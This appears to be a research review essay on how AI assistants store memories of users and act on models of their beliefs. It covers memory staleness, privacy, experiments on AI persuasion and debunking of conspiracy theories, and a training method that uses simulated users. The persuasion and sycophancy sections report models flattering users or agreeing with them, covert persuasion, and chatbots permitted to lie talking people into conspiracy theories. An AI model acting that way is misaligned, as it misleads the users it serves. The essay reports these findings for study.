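OpenAI has made the most progress on keeping memories current as time passes. Notes in its old system tended to go out of date, so a user who had once asked for dinner in Singapore might keep getting restaurants there after flying home. The new system can revise "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This works because a trip has an end date. Ana's belief about the bus has no end date, and she might read the new timetable on any day without telling the assistant. Even if she mentioned that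 she now leaves home at 7:30, the assistant might not infer that her belief had changed, since models sometimes miss changes that users state outright.

### A summary and a full record can behave differently

Even a summary that leaves out nothing relevant can change how a model responds to new information. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this in November 2026 with coin tosses, where there is a correct way to learn from evidence. If a coin could have any bias and has landed heads *k* times in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is:

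(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

One head in two tosses gives an estimate of 0.5 for the probability of heads, and so do 20 heads in 40. But if the next toss is heads, the first estimate rises to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51. The same estimate can be easy or hard to change, depending on how much evidence is behind it.

The researchers gave nine open-weight models either a list of up to 64 coin tosses or a count of the heads and tails. The order of the tosses is irrelevant, so the two versions contain the same evidence. They then added the same new tosses to both versions and calculated how many tosses' worth of weight the model gave the old evidence, which should be 64 if the old evidence was 64 tosses.

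Across the nine models, the list carried as much weight as 20 to 53 tosses, and the summary as much as 9 to 151. In five of the six models that ran on the researchers' own machines, the list and the summary led to different conclusions after 16 new tosses, even when the researchers had matched them on the current estimate. The summary was sometimes harder to change than the list and sometimes easier. The largest models, with up to 397 billion parameters, were no more accurate than the smallest.

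These differences matter when new evidence arrives. Suppose 48 of the 64 tosses were heads, so the estimate is 0.74, and then only 4 of the next 16 are heads. The correct new estimate is 0.65. A model that treats the summary as worth 9 tosses would drop to about 0.43, and one that treats it as worth 151 would stay near 0.70, although both started at 0.74.

Li and colleagues argue that the models store an answer but not how much evidence supports it, and have to work that out from the text each time. When the models first reasoned in writing and stated the counts, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. But they followed the written count even when it was wrong, so this helps only if they count correctly.

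A coin is much simpler than a person, and the experiment tested the models' own estimates rather than their estimates of what someone else believes. It also didn't use real assistant memories, which are likely to cause more trouble. The summaries in the experiment included the full counts, while a note such as "User takes the 8:00 bus" doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. If Ana later complains that she waited half an hour for nothing, one model might drop the note at once, while another might keep it and attribute the wait to traffic.

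### Continuity and privacy

Memory is meant to save people from repeating themselves. In OpenAI's example, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for a flash setup. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long checklist of parts that might be compatible, but with memory it recommends a product that fits the photographer's camera and housing. Likewise, a vegetarian needs to mention their diet only once.

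OpenAI also reports that its memory works better than it did. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's figures for 2025 and 2026. Accuracy in recalling facts about the user rose from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent, and in following preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent. On questions where the passage of time matters, it rose from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent, so about a quarter of those answers were still wrong. These tests use prompts that call for memory, which means they don't reveal how often a note affects a response where the user would rather it didn't. (A separate worry, which takes an experiment to check, is that memory makes assistants agree with their users more.)

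The privacy case against memory is that people share information for one purpose and the assistant keeps it for other purposes. Zaman and Hoque use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, that information should move only in ways that fit the setting where someone shared it. Someone who asks about a cough may not expect a note about a "persistent dry cough" to remain in her profile. Other notes recorded treatment for opioid addiction, or combined a person's age, work and depression in a single entry. Such a profile could harm the person it describes if it leaked or if a relative used the same device.

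It is less clear how common this is. A language model classified 41 per cent of the entries as containing health information, but in most of these the information was something like the user's age or occupation. The same model gave 82 per cent of all entries a score intended for text with no personal health data, so the true share may be below a fifth. About 3.6 per cent of entries counted as high or extreme risk, as did about the same share of conversations, so the figures don't support Zaman and Hoque's claim that memory disproportionately keeps the riskiest details.

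### Warnings and other remedies

Dash and colleagues propose warning people before they send a message. Their tool, Attribution Shield, predicts the note ChatGPT might save and suggests a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged that at least 94 per cent of the new versions revealed less about the user. Two of the researchers thought that about nine in ten still got a useful response.

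Rewording has a drawback when the assistant needs the personal detail. The assistant has a chance to notice Ana's mistake if she asks where her 8:00 bus stops, but not if she asks only where buses stop in general.

Other proposals give people more control over what the assistant saves, without changing the message. *Ghost of the past* (2024) tested MemoAnalyzer with 36 people over five days. The tool shows users the private information in a model's memory and helps them manage it. Zaman and Hoque suggest a small notice whenever the assistant saves something about health, with buttons to undo or edit it, and separate settings for different subjects. When they tried ChatGPT, its "memory updated" notice didn't always appear. Claude now has a version of both the notice and the settings. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August 2026, explains that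 users who allow sensitive topics see a notice each time Claude saves something about one. Claude never stores some facts, such as immigration status, even with permission.

These controls work best when a note misdescribes the user. Someone who dislikes Nirvana can see that the note is wrong and delete it. But if Ana finds "User takes the 8:00 bus" in her memory settings, it will look right to her, because she believes there is an 8:00 bus. A warning about sensitive topics wouldn't flag it either. The assistant could avoid the problem by recording that Ana *thinks* the bus runs, when she said so and who told her, but it would then be storing more about her and something about her colleague.

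## Experiments on acting upon a model of someone's beliefs

In most experiments where a system acts on a model of someone's beliefs, the system tries to change the person's mind about politics or conspiracy theories, though some experiments are about ordinary advice.

### Answering people's own reasons

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether a chatbot could talk people out of conspiracy theories. They suspected that standard rebuttals fail because two believers in the same theory may rely on quite different evidence. (Moore and colleagues' belief network, which gives everyone the same few supporting beliefs, has this problem too.) So they had each participant supply the evidence for the chatbot to answer:

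1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and what convinced them of it.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone below 50.
3. In the treatment group, the model received the participant's explanation and rating, with an instruction to argue against the theory. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. The control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic.
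4. Participants rated their belief again straight afterwards. In the first of two studies, they also did so after ten days and two months.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, 27.4 per cent of the treatment group ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. Belief hadn't significantly recovered two months later. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, for people who rated the theory as extremely important to their worldview.

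Those figures come from the original article, about which *Science* issued an expression of concern in 2026. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and still report a fall in belief of about 20 per cent that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

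The conversations seem to work. But because the control group heard no arguments against their theory, the experiment can't separate the benefit of tailoring the arguments from the benefit of eight minutes of good counter-evidence.

Several follow-ups have the same limitation. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that the chatbot was an expert rather than an AI, and found no significant difference. Belief fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other poorly supported claims. The researchers credit targeted evidence, but every participant received it, so the study did not isolate its effect. An independent team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots work despite people perceiving them as AI, not because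 of it. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the debunking conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, compared two kinds of tailoring among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. One chatbot tailored its fact-checking to information and the other to the participant's values. Both reduced belief more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of tailoring, because both chatbots answered the participant's own claim and a plain denial differs from a conversation in many other ways.

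### Taking the personal information away

Researchers need to run the same model with and without information about the person to isolate the effect of personalisation. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) did this in debates between a participant and either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent had demographic and political facts about the participant.

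GPT-4 with the facts raised the odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent by 81.2 per cent, compared with human opponents who had no such facts. GPT-4 without them raised the odds by 21.9 per cent, which could easily be chance. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that the difference between the two versions of GPT-4 was statistically significant (P = 0.04), but in an *Author Correction* from September 2026 they explain that this was a calculation error and the correct figure is P = 0.07. Their best estimate is still that the facts raised the odds by 48.7 per cent, but the plausible range runs from a slight decrease to more than a doubling. The experiment was too small to settle whether the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive.

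Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had far more data, from 76,977 British adults who discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. They tried three methods of personalisation:

- putting the participant's initial attitude, and written reasons for it, in the prompt;
- fine-tuning the model on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts;
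- using a reward model with the same information to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no personalisation method added more than one point. By comparison, telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised its total effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points.

This result need not contradict Costello and colleagues, whose model also received people's written reasons, because they compared a tailored argument with no argument. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations that started with personal information to conversations that started without it. A model without a profile still receives the participant's messages, and the first one or two may reveal their reasons. The 0.43 points therefore probably measure the benefit of having that information from the start, rather than the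 benefit of responding to the person. Conversations were also 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message, although they had room for more facts.

Written messages avoid this problem, since the model learns nothing from the reader. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reviewed three trials of such messages, none of which found a significant difference between targeted and untargeted ones. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which messages that GPT-4 tailored to as many as nine personal attributes did no better than a good generic message. But attributes like age and party are weak evidence of why someone holds an opinion. A cleaner test would give some participants a rebuttal of their own reasons and others an equally detailed rebuttal of someone else's, as in the shuffled-profile check from the survey studies.

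*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on decisions, found a much larger effect than Hackenburg and colleagues did. When an AI personalised its advice to the user's context, 59.2 per cent of participants reconsidered, compared with 35.0 per cent when it didn't. Participants didn't rate the personalised AI as more trustworthy, likeable or competent. They did feel more influenced by it, but noticing the influence didn't seem to help them resist it. Reconsidering a decision on the spot is a smaller step than changing a political opinion, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

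### Persuasion without the user's knowledge

People in these experiments generally knew they were discussing the topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested covert persuasion, which is closer to what critics fear. The researchers built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion.

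Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Some of the other participants had a single open conversation about basic income at the end, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 30 points on a 100-point scale, these shifts would be about 1 point and 11 points.

The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the open conversation, because the researchers measured it soon afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Even after such a decline, the open conversation would have had about four times the effect of eight weeks of hints. The result may not apply to subjects that come up more often than basic income, but it is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily change someone's politics through passing hints.

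### Agreeing with the user

A system can also use its model of a person to agree with them. Sycophancy is a system's tendency to tell users what they already think or want to hear. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether real conversation histories make it worse. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks, making 90 requests each on average.

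The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each description ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o scored the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5 per cent of the time.

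Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile written from that history. The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | With the full history | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
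| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Gemini sided with the user in under a third of its answers without a profile and about three quarters with one. But it isn't clear that the information about the user caused this. The prompt containing the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, which some models may have taken as an instruction to be nice. Conversations unrelated to the user also raised sycophancy, by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama. In the two models checked, how well the model understood a user's personality made no significant difference.

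The results for politics were different. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's history, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. The history alone made no significant difference. But when students said that the model had described their political views very accurately, they rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to those views than when it had inferred nothing. This is better evidence of a model acting on what it has inferred about a person, though it comes from only 38 students.

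Jain and colleagues couldn't test the memory features of commercial assistants. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) partly fills this gap with a benchmark for three popular memory systems. It finds that such systems may increase sycophancy from one session to the next.

The results on advice seem to conflict with the KaBLE tests, where models often corrected users' false beliefs without acknowledging that the users held them. The difference may be that a factual question has an answer the model can rely on, whereas "Was I wrong?" leaves the model freer to say what the user wants to hear. A model could therefore correct Ana about her bus and still assure her that she was right to shout at the driver.

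### Training models to attend to the user's state

Developers could also train a model to use evidence about a user's beliefs and goals. The difficulty is that ordinary conversations contain few examples of what a well-informed assistant would have said. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, got around this by inventing the users:

1. A language model plays a user with a fixed background and a written mental state, which includes goals, values, mood and trust in the assistant. The state changes as the conversation goes on.
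2. A second role, the "Oracle", is an assistant that can read this state. It replies to each message knowing what the user hasn't said.
3. The researchers fine-tune a smaller model, the student, on the Oracle's replies. The student sees the conversation but never the mental state.

The student can't learn to read minds this way. The best it can do is to match the Oracle's replies averaged over every state that fits the conversation:

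P(reply | conversation) = sum over states of P(state | conversation) × P(reply | conversation, state)

Suppose many simulated users ask where the 8:00 bus stops, 60 per cent of them are using the old timetable, and the Oracle corrects only those users. If nothing else in the conversation distinguishes them from the rest, the student will learn to mention the new time in a random 60 per cent of these conversations. It therefore learns what people who talk like Ana tend to believe, and can judge her own beliefs more accurately only when she gives it further clues.

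The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after training on the full data set.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing answers that follow a user's preferences | +33.4 | +40.9 | +26.6 |
| Predicting a character's belief | +13.0 | +24.8 | −8.2 |
| Predicting a character's action | +7.5 | +17.8 | −7.0 |

OLMo became much better at following preferences but worse at reasoning about beliefs, so a model can improve at one without improving at the other. The gains also started from low scores. Qwen's score for predicting beliefs rose from 31 to 44 per cent, while GPT-5-mini scored 93.5 per cent without this training.

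None of these results come from real users. People checked a sample of 1,240 training conversations and approved 98 per cent of them, but this shows only that the simulated conversations were coherent. Simulated users can also mislead researchers about whether personalisation works. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes a study in which simulations predicted that personalised chatbots would make people behave in more environmentally friendly ways, but personalisation made no significant difference when the researchers tested it on real people.

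### When to act on a user model

Wang and colleagues argue that useful help has to reflect what a person knows, wants and can do. This is most obvious in teaching, where a tutor who doesn't know that a student always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger can only repeat the lesson. Costello and colleagues make a similar case for debunking, since there is no point in rebutting evidence that the person never relied on.

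The objection is that the same information can help a system to mislead, by suggesting which argument will work on Ana and which fact to leave out. Chatbots whose instructions allow lying can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. If a model explains immigration policy to each user from that user's point of view, two neighbours may end up with different ideas of what the policy is.

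In political persuasion, the evidence so far suggests that a model of the individual adds little to what a chatbot can do without one, although both sides tend to assume it adds a lot. If so, deleting Ana's profile would do little to protect her from a persuasive chatbot or to stop a truthful one from correcting her. The objection is stronger for advice and decisions, where the measured effects are larger.

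One compromise is for a system to adapt its explanations to each person but make the same factual claims to everyone. Jain and colleagues recommend something close to this. They accept that advice can depend on the user, but think factual answers shouldn't change in meaning between users.

The compromise works well in the bus example. If Ana asks where the 8:00 stops, the assistant can answer "Stop C, but it now leaves at 7:40." If her neighbour asks where the 7:40 stops, "Stop C" is enough. The answers differ because Ana and her neighbour have different beliefs, but they are consistent, and neither person would be misled by the other's answer.

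The carbon tax is a harder case. An assistant might tell Ana that the tax would cut emissions and tell her neighbour that it would raise petrol prices. Both claims could be true, and the assistant might confirm either to anyone who asked, but each person would get a one-sided picture. So the rule has to cover omissions too. To check this, a developer could run the same question with and without the user's profile, list the claims in each answer, and look for contradictions and for missing facts that might change the user's conclusion. Jain and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for detecting sycophancy.

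A system that followed this rule would probably lose little of its ability to correct people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, appealing to people's moral values worked less well than giving them facts or just telling the model to be persuasive. Hopkins and colleagues likewise found no significant advantage in tailoring to values. An instruction to say only accurate things also makes chatbots much less persuasive when they argue for conspiracy theories, so the rule would restrict dishonest persuasion more than honest correction.

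Changing only the manner of an explanation can also do harm. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an earlier finding that personalisation made users more likely to see an AI as a friend than as a tool. An assistant with last year's timetable will give everyone the same wrong time, and a friendly style that suits Ana may make her less likely to check it.

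How sure a system needs to be before it acts depends on the consequences of a mistake. If missing the bus would delay Ana by 30 minutes and reading an unnecessary reminder would take her five seconds, the reminder is worth giving when the probability that she has the wrong time is above 5/1,800, or about 0.3 per cent. The assistant can judge that from general knowledge about passengers. It needs to know more about Ana herself if the correction is a ten-minute lesson, or if the right correction depends on why she is wrong. Her opinion on the carbon tax is not a mistake to correct, so unless she asks for help thinking it through, a record of it is mainly useful for flattering her or changing her mind.
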